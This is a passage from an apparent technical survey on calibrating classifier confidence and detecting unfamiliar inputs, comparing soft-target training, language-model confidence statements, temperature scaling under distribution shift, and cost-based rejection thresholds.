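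Soft Augmentation lowered the error of a 50-layer ResNet by 1.0 points on ImageNet and by 1.7 points on ImageNet-V2, so the improvement carried over to a natural shift. On ImageNet pictures with 80% of their area covered by square patches, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 19.0%, but this network also used RandAugment, a set of random image changes. The ECE of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 fell from 4.9% to 1.8% when Soft Augmentation was combined with another such set, TrivialAugment. It is therefore unclear how much of these two gains comes from the softened targets. The ECE was also measured on unaltered test pictures, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell at the right rate as more of a picture was hidden.

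A single softening curve can't suit every image. Liu, Yan and colleagues point out that a mostly hidden tiger may be recognizable from its stripes alone, while people could mistake a barely visible cloak for almost any other clothing.

Stutz and colleagues tested their method with a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean pictures. They searched for changes to each picture that would produce a confident mistake. The table shows CIFAR-10 error rates among accepted pictures, except in the noise row, which shows the share of noise images the network wrongly accepted. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same kind of altered pictures but keeps their original labels.

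| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Attack of the size used in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Same attack at twice the size | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Attack limited by overall change instead of change per pixel | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
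| Corrupted pictures | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

Low confidence extended well to noise and to a type of attack absent from training, but hardly at all to the same attack at twice the size. This depends on the dataset, since on house numbers the larger attack caused a 53.1% error rate, compared with 88.4% for adversarial training. The result for corrupted pictures is hard to interpret, because a network can lower its error rate among accepted pictures by rejecting more pictures. None of these tests uses photographs of unknown classes.

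The softened target also explains the better accuracy on clean pictures. If a goldfinch photograph and a siskin photograph differ by no more than ε, ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier to be highly confident in both "goldfinch" and "siskin" for the same image. With softening, the target based on the goldfinch photograph fades to uniform at distance ε, so the siskin photograph's own label decides its prediction. Stutz and colleagues prove this for an example with two data points.

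### Blends of known classes

Mixup trains a network on blends of two known pictures, as one of the MixOE experiments did, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

blend = λ × first picture + (1 − λ) × second picture

target = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

As in MixOE, λ comes from a beta distribution with parameter α. When α is well below 1, most blends consist almost entirely of one picture.

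Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that mixup improves calibration if α is small. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 2.3% to 1.9% with α = 0.4 but rose to 10% with α = 1, because the network became underconfident. They also trained networks on blended pictures, each with the full label of the picture that had the larger share. These networks did not get the same calibration benefit, which suggests that the blended labels contribute to it as well as the extra variety of pictures.

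Strong blending can also produce contradictory targets. A blend of a goldfinch and a greenfinch might look like a real siskin, but its target gives "siskin" no probability.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested confidence away from the training data by moving test pictures step by step in random directions. An ordinary network's confidence fell, then rose again as the pictures became unrecognisable. With mixup, confidence fell gradually, much as accuracy did. Mixup also raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of unknown classes from 80.6% to 83.3%, and for detecting random noise from 73.3% to 95.9%. The researchers tested only one architecture and one set of known classes.

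*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite effect on detection in a broader comparison. The experiments covered two architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three OOD datasets for each training set. Mixup lowered the AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations, even though it made the networks more accurate on corrupted images. The table gives results for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

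| Measure | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| AUROC against house numbers | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% |
| AUROC against Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

Pinto and colleagues explain that a mixup network almost never trains on an unblended picture, so it learns to give uncertain outputs for everything, including unblended pictures of known classes. As with label smoothing, this lowers the AUROC only if uncertainty rises more on known pictures than on unknown ones. Their remedy, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on unblended pictures. The best setting for α then rises from about 0.2 to between 10 and 20, so most blends are close to half and half. The network learns to be confident on unblended pictures and uncertain on inputs that fall between them. Training takes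 about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

Later calibration studies have also reached conflicting results on mixup. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms an earlier finding that a mixup network can be worse calibrated than an ordinary one after temperature scaling of both. But *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) reports that on three small-image datasets with label noise, ordinary networks remained worse calibrated than mixup networks even after temperature scaling.

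Mixup also combines badly with ensembles. Averaging several networks tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence, which helps if the networks are overconfident. Mixup networks are often underconfident already, and *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that the two reductions in confidence add up in all three kinds of ensemble it tested. Its solution is to apply mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident.

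### Targets from another network

A trained network, the teacher, can supply soft targets for a second network, the student. This is knowledge distillation, and the target is

target for class k = (1 − α) y_k + α × the teacher's probability for class k

The softness now depends on the picture. A teacher network may give one goldfinch photograph 0.98 and a more puzzling one 0.70. Lee and Cheon tested whether the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs can pass from one network to another through soft labels on known pictures alone. They trained a teacher with outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, then trained two students only on known pictures with the teacher's soft labels. One student had the teacher's architecture, and the other was a DenseNet with about half as many parameters. The table gives AUROCs.

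| Unfamiliar inputs | Teacher | Student, same architecture | Student, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| House numbers | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The students matched the teacher in almost every comparison and did better on digits, although they were trained without outliers. They also avoided the loss of accuracy and calibration that usually comes with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6% and raised ECE from 12.1% to 14.8%, while the student had an accuracy of 76.8% and an ECE of 10.6%.

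Distillation still requires a teacher trained with outliers, because students of ordinary teachers are only about as good at detection as those teachers. Lee and Cheon conclude that soft labels on known pictures can produce a good detector, but they leave open how to find such labels without a good detector to supply them.

### Targets from the network's own early training

Soft targets can also come from an earlier copy of the same network. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that calibration is often best early in training. After that, accuracy improves a little while confidence rises too far. Their method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration, freezes a copy of the network at this early stage and derives two soft targets from it. The first is the copy's own prediction. For the second, the method averages the copy's last-layer features for each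 class into a prototype, then turns a picture's similarity to each prototype into class probabilities.

The loss adds two penalties, with weights α and β between 0.1 and 0.3, for departing from these two predictions. Minimising it is equivalent to training on a single averaged target:

target = (label + α × early prediction + β × prototype prediction) / (1 + α + β)

Suppose both weights are 0.2, and for a photo of a distant siskin the early network gave "siskin" a probability of 0.60 and the prototypes gave it 0.50. The target for "siskin" is then 1.22/1.4 = 0.87. For a sharp close-up with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the target is 0.99. The target can't fall below 1/1.4, or 0.71, however uncertain the early network was.

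For a 50-layer ResNet, the method reduced ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with slightly better accuracy. Using a later copy of the network as the anchor gave ECEs of 2.1% and 6.2%, so most of the benefit depends on choosing an early one. Xie and colleagues use validation data to choose the stopping point, and stopping too early lowers accuracy. On corrupted versions of the same datasets, the method had lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity.

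The method improved calibration without making detection worse, unlike fixed smoothing in Lee and Cheon's experiments. In four pairings of known and unknown small-image datasets, AUROC rose by an average of 1.3 points and FPR95 fell by 1.8 points. These gains were small, and FPR95 was still between 56% and 67%.

Xie and colleagues also tested language models on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options act as classes. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions and then tested it on three other question sets. For language models, the anchor is the original model or a copy saved during the first few steps of fine-tuning. The table gives ECEs. IB-EDL is a competing method that limits how much evidence the model can assign to an answer.

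| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-EDL | Early anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (same as training) | 6.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Hard science (ARC-Challenge) | 18.3% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| General science (SciQ) | 6.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 25.4% | 16.1% | 12.5% |

The early anchor halved the ECE on two of the shifted collections and more than halved it on SciQ. But the ECE on everyday knowledge was still seven times that on the training topic, so confidence fell much less than accuracy did. Accuracy on hard science questions was also 2.2 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

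### Targets from people

If 51 people look at a blurry photograph and 40 say "siskin", 9 "greenfinch" and 2 "goldfinch", their answers can serve directly as a target of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04:

target for class k = share of people who chose class k

For *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson and colleagues collected about half a million human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, an average of 51 per picture. They called the dataset CIFAR-10H. They found that networks trained on the distributions of these judgements generalised better to test sets increasingly far from the training data. The cost of collecting so many judgements limits the approach.

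A calibrated classifier's confidence need not match the share of people who chose the correct label. If the bird in the photograph really is a siskin, a network that always recognises such birds can be calibrated at a confidence close to 1, even though a fifth of the people got it wrong. For some language tasks on which people disagree, though, there may be no single correct answer.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much this choice matters by fitting the temperature of nine networks twice, once to ordinary labels and once to human label distributions. Fitting to ordinary labels always left the network more confident and gave a worse Brier score against the human distributions. The difference in score was only 0.002 to 0.003 for picture classifiers on CIFAR-10H, but 0.045 to 0.134 for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

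The type of label may not fully explain the large differences for language. The language test, ChaosNLI, consists of especially ambiguous sentence pairs, and the temperature based on human labels came from half of that test. For the model with the largest difference, this temperature also reduced ECE against ordinary majority labels, from 24.1% to 4.1%, so some of the benefit must come from adjusting to harder questions. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern as temperature scaling. But Dogah corrected only the outputs of trained networks and did not train on human labels or test shifted inputs, so the study can't show whether human targets help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs.

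### Training language models to state their confidence

A language model that reasons before answering can write down its confidence as a number. What the number should mean depends on when the model writes it. Before reasoning, it can only reflect how often the model solves such a question. Afterwards, it can take the actual answer into account. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state both and give each its own target:

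target before reasoning = share of the model's attempts at this question that are right

target after answering = 1 if this answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

If six of eight attempts are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight. The second target is 1 for the six right attempts and 0 for the two wrong ones. Training rewards the model for right answers and penalises the squared difference between each stated confidence and its target.

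Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. GPQA has difficult science questions, TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions, of which each model answered only about 5% correctly. The table gives the ECE of the confidence the models stated after answering. "Best single" is the lowest ECE on that test among methods where the model states its confidence only once. "Swapped" is CALIBER with its two targets exchanged.

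| Test questions | 7B: best single | 7B: swapped | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: best single | 30B: swapped | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 12.7% | 12.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 12.1% | 12.8% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 46.4% | 52.9% | 29.6% | 37.4% | 53.6% | 39.9% |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE on five of the six shifted tests. A swapped version used the soft target, the average over all attempts, for the final confidence and was worse calibrated on all six. Averaging discards the evidence in the particular answer, so a softer target isn't always better. For methods that make a single estimate after answering, the hard target gave a lower ECE than the soft one on three of the six shifted tests and a higher ECE on the other three.

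Good calibration again did not guarantee that confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the 7B model's AUROC was only 58.5%, lower than that of several methods with a higher ECE. The 30B model reached 73.1%. On average over the shifted tests, the 7B model raised its confidence by 5 points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. On SimpleQA, where about 5% of answers were right, the ECE was 30% to 40%, so the stated confidence was still several times too high.

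## Recalibrating a trained classifier for shifted inputs

Retraining a network to fix its confidence takes a lot of compute, and many developers use networks that somebody else trained. They can instead leave the network unchanged and fit a small correction to its outputs. The standard correction, temperature scaling, works very well on inputs like the training data. It does little for shifted inputs, because developers usually fit it only on clean inputs.

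### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For the sharp goldfinch image, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the classifier's confidence is 0.94 at T = 1. It drops to 0.74 at T = 2 and rises to 0.997 at T = 0.5. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the three finch classes approaches one third.

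To choose T, developers find the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures that the network did not train on. This search took Guo and colleagues about ten steps, a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. For their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. Multiplying the logits by a full matrix overfitted the small calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.49%. All these methods assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

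Dividing the logits by T never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. But it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives one picture logits of 3 for two classes and −10 for the other eight, and gives a second picture 2 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At T = 1, the first picture has the higher confidence, 0.50 against 0.45. At T = 0.5, the second does, 0.86 against 0.50.

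| Temperature | Confidence on the first picture | Confidence on the second picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The first picture's leading classes are tied, and no temperature can separate them. The second has one class clearly ahead of many weaker ones, whose probabilities shrink at a low temperature. With only two classes, confidence depends on a single logit gap, so temperature can't change how pictures rank by confidence. Results from Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, suggest how large the effect is in real networks. When they used confidence to separate known pictures from photographs of textures, temperature scaling raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 74.8% for a CIFAR-100 network and from 81.4% to 81.7% for an ImageNet one.

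### Why one temperature fails under shift

Suppose the finch network's largest logit exceeds each of the other two by 5 on every clean photograph and by 4 on every badly blurred one. The network gets 94% of the clean photographs and 52% of the blurred ones right.

| Temperature | Fitted on | Confidence on clean photographs | Confidence on blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no correction) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
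| 1.45 | Clean photographs | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | Equal numbers of both | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5.2 | Blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Calibration requires a temperature of 1.45 for the clean photographs and 5.2 for the blurred ones. A developer who has only clean photographs can find the first value but not the second.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this failure on aerial and satellite images. They took 16 image encoders, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and trained only a linear output layer on top of each. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial cloud at five severities. At severity 3, average accuracy over four datasets had fallen from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and from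 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Good calibration on clean images also did not help in choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' ranking by clean ECE with their ranking under cloud using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. At severity 3, τ was 0.07.

They tried two alternatives to temperature scaling. The first was an ensemble of five output layers, which lowered the ECE somewhat at severity 3 but left most of the error. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles of separately trained networks did much better under shift. The five output layers here all receive the same features from one encoder, so cloud probably causes similar errors in all of them.

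The second alternative was a Gaussian-process output layer. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a distance-based kernel, which gave unstable results for several encoders, and then settled on a linear one. Unlike the Gaussian process in SNGP, a linear kernel doesn't make similarity fade with distance, so the experiment provides little evidence about distance-aware output layers.

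### Fitting on corrupted pictures

If clean calibration pictures contain no information about shift, developers can corrupt some of them. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) add random noise at ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps from its level on clean pictures to chance. They then fit an ordinary correction to all the pictures and test it on other changes, such as rotation, blur and fog. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ECE with temperature scaling fell from 0.158 to 0.053.

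The noisy pictures improved temperature scaling for nine of the eleven networks, but they raised the ECE of an ImageNet VGG19 from 0.045 to 0.093. On clean pictures, calibration was about as poor with the new temperatures as with no correction. This happens because a temperature fitted on both kinds of picture, such as the 2.5 in the finch table, is a compromise that is wrong for each.

Isotonic regression improved more, with average ECE falling for all eleven networks, for example from 0.142 to 0.037 for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It also stayed well calibrated on clean pictures. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature isn't flexible enough to cover the whole range from clean to unrecognisable pictures. In the finch example, a step function could turn 0.99 into 0.94 and 0.96 into 0.52, which no temperature can do. The scores of real clean and corrupted pictures overlap,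 so the correction is never that exact. Isotonic regression can also change the predicted class, although accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, avoid the compromise by fitting several temperatures. They pixelate the calibration pictures at five intensities and fit one temperature for each intensity and one for the clean set. For a new batch of pictures, they use the temperature fitted on the set whose mean confidence is closest to the batch's. About 100 unlabelled pictures are enough to estimate the batch's mean confidence. The table compares the ECEs from this matched temperature with those from a pooled one, fitted on all six sets together. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and its row averages the results over twelve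 changes of style.

| Test pictures | No correction | Clean temperature | Pooled | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (closest to the original) | 8.77% | 4.81% | 4.71% | 4.44% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 22.29% | 16.09% | 15.86% | 10.71% |
| Office-Home | 13.95% | 13.89% | 12.47% | 14.32% |

Matching helped greatly with sketches but did slightly worse than no correction on Office-Home. On four of the twelve Office-Home shifts, the matched and clean temperatures gave identical errors, presumably because the network was so confident that the method picked the clean set. The method also shares the weakness that Qadeer and colleagues found in using mean confidence as a guide to accuracy, and it needs all the pictures in a batch to have shifted in roughly the same way.

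Pictures from real sources can replace artificially corrupted ones. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses labelled pictures from several related collections and, in its simplest method, fits one temperature to all of them. More varied collections are more likely to overlap with later inputs, but few developers have several labelled collections available for calibration.

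### A temperature for each input

Another approach calculates the temperature separately for every picture. In density-aware calibration, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, make it depend on how far the picture is from the training data:

T(x) = w_0 + Σ_l w_l s_l

Here s_l is the distance in layer l from the picture's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. The weights w_l can't be negative, since a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers.

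In the finch example, suppose the method uses one layer, with w_0 = 0.5 and w_1 = 5. If clean photographs lie at a distance of 0.2 and blurred ones at 0.9, their temperatures are 1.5 and 5. Confidence is then 0.93 on clean photographs and 0.53 on blurred ones, close to the accuracies of 94% and 52%.

The method learns the weights from differences in distance among clean validation pictures. It therefore needs no corrupted pictures, but its formula has to extrapolate for strongly shifted ones. Adding the method to temperature scaling lowered the ECE, averaged over all severities of corruption, from 11.5% to 6.5% for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100 and from 4.5% to 3.5% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. For an Xception network, the ECE stayed at 8.8%. The fitted weights concentrated on a few hidden layers and never on the logits, although most corrections use only the logits. Detection improved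 only a little. The AUROC of an ImageNet network rose from 84.9% to 85.5% with photographs of 200 unknown ObjectNet classes as OOD inputs.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea from image classification to locating objects in three dimensions, using a learned density model instead of nearest neighbours.

Kim and Kwon set the temperature from the logits alone, using their energy:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

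Unlike confidence, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. It is −4.1 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, but 5.9 for −6, −9 and −10. Correct predictions tend to have lower energy than mistakes. Kim and Kwon fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones, then adjust the ordinary temperature T_0:

T(x) = T_0 − θ_1 × P_correct(E) + θ_2 × P_wrong(E)

The two curves give the density of each group at energy E, and θ_1 and θ_2 are fitted weights. The group of wrong predictions includes a few pictures of unknown classes, such as 100 pictures of house numbers alongside 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures together, a DenseNet's average ECE was 4.5% with this method, compared with 9.3% for temperature scaling and 5.8% for a version of isotonic regression. On ImageNet the difference was smaller, with 4.9% for this method and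 5.5% for temperature scaling.

The formula has a weakness far from the calibration data. Both bell curves fall to zero at extreme energies, so an input with enormous logits gets the ordinary temperature T_0, even though such inputs most need their confidence lowered. The comparison was also uneven, because only the energy method learned from pictures of unknown classes.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

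Roschewitz and colleagues removed that unfairness by giving the other corrections the same pictures. Their eight tasks cover two sets of everyday objects and animals with new subtypes at test time, wildlife camera images from new locations, photographs against drawings and other styles, and four kinds of medical image. For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models (five for medical images). They trained each with five loss functions, for a total of 420 models.

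They added photographs of textures to the calibration set, labelled each with a uniform distribution over the classes, and fitted the correction as usual. For single models, this improved calibration under shift with every correction they tried, on both ECE and the Brier score. When all the corrections were fitted with textures, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy method, so most of that method's advantage seems to come from the additional pictures.

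The textures don't need to resemble the task's images, and they helped with mammograms as well as animal photographs. This is probably because they just raise the temperature. Suppose a developer fits the finch network's temperature on 1,000 clean photographs and 100 textures, and the leading logit is ahead by 4 on the textures. The best temperature rises from 1.45 to about 1.73. Confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.83 on blurred photographs, which is still far too high, and from 0.94 to 0.90 on clean ones, which is now too low.

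In the experiments, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on clean ID inputs for five of the eight tasks, sometimes much worse. The best number of textures varied between tasks. With about 10% as many textures as ID calibration images, neither ID nor shifted calibration could improve without harming the other for most corrections and tasks.

Density-aware calibration succeeded on artificial corruption, but its benefits didn't carry over reliably to these realistic shifts. It helped substantially with mammograms from other scanners, made two corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks.

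The choice of loss function made a consistent difference only for models that were not corrected after training. Among those trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither technique was as consistent alone. On the two tasks with new subtypes, the combination had half the ECE of ordinary training. Its uncorrected probabilities were not significantly different from those of models corrected with textures. Since smoothing can damage the ranking of predictions by confidence, ordinary training followed by a correction looks safer for a system that also has to reject inputs.

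### Foundation models and ensembles

Under shift, fine-tuned foundation models remained better calibrated than models trained from scratch, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, so the benefit comes from pretraining, not size. Textures improved the foundation models further, and temperature scaling with textures had the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

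Pretraining can improve calibration and still leave a large error under a severe shift, so this is compatible with the extreme overconfidence of foundation models under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretraining with each other, not with training from scratch. They also kept the encoders frozen, and cloud at severity 3 removes far more information than most of the realistic shifts.

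Roschewitz and colleagues combined random sets of three models into ensembles. With every correction, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. Adding textures to the calibration set often made the ensembles worse under shift, which reverses the finding for single models. The ensembles worsened even more on ID inputs. Averaging already lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. If two finch networks give "siskin" 0.80 and a third gives it 0.10, the average is 0.57. Calibrating with textures lowers each member's confidence before averaging, so the two reductions are probably too large together, as they are when developers combine mixup with ensembles.

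Fitting a temperature for each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature after averaging gave better in-distribution calibration. Averaging makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on clean images, so a temperature fitted afterward sharpens its output. It also sharpens the output on shifted images, which probably undoes part of the useful effect of averaging.

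### Choosing a method

These results suggest the following order of choices:

1. Start from a pretrained foundation model and fine-tune it, if a suitable one exists.
2. If the budget allows several models, fit an ordinary temperature for each on clean data and then average their probabilities. Leave unrelated images out of the calibration set.
3. With a single model, add unrelated images equal to about 10% of the calibration set, give them uniform labels and fit one temperature. Use fewer if ID calibration suffers too much.
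4. If no later correction is possible, train with label smoothing and entropy regularisation together, provided that the system doesn't also use confidence to reject inputs.
5. Try density-aware calibration or corrupted calibration pictures only with labelled examples of a realistic shift to test them on, since both can make calibration worse.

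## Turning graded confidence into a detection decision

A system in use has to decide from each confidence score whether to return the predicted label, pass the picture to a person or discard it. The right action depends on how much harm mistakes do, how much work reviews take, how common unknown inputs are, and whether low confidence is a sign of an unknown input at all.

### What a graded score adds to a yes or no

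A detector that outputs only "known" or "unknown" fixes the balance between missed unknowns and false alarms in advance. With a graded score, users can choose that balance later and change it as needed. A bird survey that publishes its records might accept only names with a confidence of at least 0.90, while a hobbyist's app might use 0.50 with the same network. Users can also set aside a middle band of uncertain pictures for human review, and reviewers with little time can start with the least confident ones. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the example of a diagnostic model that hands its low-confidence cases to a doctor.

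One of the MixOE tests by Zhang and colleagues shows how much information a yes/no output loses. On one split of the butterfly species, the network trained with linear blends separated known from unknown species with an AUROC of 78.3%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known butterflies, it rejected 32.6% of the unknown ones. If a user keeps only these yes/no answers, many pairs of one known and one unknown butterfly are tied, and each tie counts half:

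AUROC of the yes/no answers = 0.95 × 0.326 + ½ × (0.95 × 0.674 + 0.05 × 0.326) = 0.638

The first term covers pairs in which the detector accepts the known butterfly and rejects the unknown one. The bracket covers pairs in which it accepts both or rejects both. The result, 63.8%, is also the average of 95% and 32.6%.

This calculation compares a score with the same score after thresholding, so it doesn't show that graded confidence beats a detector trained separately to output yes or no. Part of the 14.5-point drop comes from the choice of threshold. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the best single threshold would give about 71%.

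Plain confidence had a slightly higher AUROC on the same split (79.3%) but rejected fewer unknown butterflies at the 95% threshold (29.9%). Users who already know their threshold should therefore compare detectors at that threshold.

These uses depend only on the order of the scores, so confidence doesn't have to fall gradually. Ranking fails only when many inputs get nearly the same score, as when a network gives 1.00 to almost everything. The actual values matter when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of a missed detection against the harm of a false alarm.

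### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong name in the bird survey costs 5 units, a review costs 1, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting a prediction with a confidence of 0.90 has an expected cost of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, so it is cheaper than a review. At 0.70 the expected cost is 1.5, so a review is cheaper. The general rule is

accept if (1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a review

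With these costs, the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) traces this cost-based approach to Chow's work between 1957 and 1970. It contrasts such rules with selective classification, which limits either the error rate or the share of inputs the system may decline. A limit may suit a team that can review 200 pictures a day but can't assign a cost to an error.

Costs can also define the middle band. Suppose discarding a picture costs 2 units if the network would have named it correctly and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of discarding is then 2 × confidence, which is less than the 1-unit cost of a review when confidence is below 0.50. The survey should therefore accept names above 0.80, discard pictures below 0.50 and review the rest.

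These thresholds are valid only if confidence is calibrated on the inputs the system receives. If the network is right on 60% of the blurred pictures to which it assigns a confidence of 0.85, accepting those predictions costs an average of 0.40 × 5 = 2 units each, twice the cost of a review. Unknown birds also make accepting predictions more costly. In an earlier example, adding 25 unknown birds to 100 known ones lowered accuracy at 0.80 confidence from 80% to 64%, which raises the expected cost of accepting each prediction from 1 unit to 1.8.

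### When unknown inputs are rare

Detection tests often use similar numbers of known and unknown inputs, but a real system may receive very few unknown ones. The table shows results for the butterfly detector, at its 95% threshold, on 10,000 inputs with different shares of unknown species.

| Share of unknown inputs | Unknown inputs caught | Unknown inputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
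|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 67 | 495 | 6% |
| 10% | 326 | 674 | 450 | 42% |
| 50% | 1,630 | 3,370 | 250 | 87% |

The AUROC is 78.3% in every row. In the original test, 23% of the butterfly pictures showed unknown species, so about two thirds of the alarms would have been right. If 1% of inputs are unknown, only one alarm in 16 is right.

Even if the detector caught all 100 unknown inputs, the 495 false alarms would remain and only 17% of alarms would be right. To reduce false alarms, the threshold has to be lower, and choosing a new one requires graded scores. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when unknown inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unknown inputs that the detector catches. Random scores would give an area about equal to the share of unknown inputs, which is 1% here,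 but an AUROC of 50%.

Some of the false alarms are still useful because they flag known butterflies that the network misnamed. The network classified 90.7% of known species correctly, so it would misname about 920 of the 9,900 known butterflies, roughly nine times the number of butterflies of unknown species. With the costs from the bird survey, reviewing all 528 alarms costs 528 units, and catching 33 unknown butterflies saves about 163. The total savings cover the cost of review if at least 73 of the 495 false alarms, or 15%, are misnamed known butterflies. This is plausible, because the network misnames 9% of all known butterflies and the alarms are for its least confident predictions.

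### The objection that confidence measures the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, argues that confidence measures how sure a classifier is about which known label is right, while detection depends on whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier trained on siskins and greenfinches but not serins gives low confidence to a silhouette that could be either known species, and high confidence to a serin with the streaks and colours of a siskin. If the serin scores higher than the silhouette, no confidence threshold can accept the silhouette and reject the serin.

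Li and colleagues found both errors in real networks. Networks were much less certain about ImageNet photographs that fit more than one label, such as those showing two objects, than about other ImageNet photographs. The AUROC for separating these ambiguous photographs from pictures of unknown classes was only about 60%. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures. Networks were as confident about these as about ImageNet photographs, and confidence and three similar scores all performed at about chance. A small network trained only on cars and trucks gave dogs the same range of confidence as trucks.

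They then tested 14 image networks on three sets of unknown pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, plain confidence accepted 66.5% of the unknown pictures on average. The largest network, trained on internet-scale data, still accepted 45% to 56%, depending on the set.

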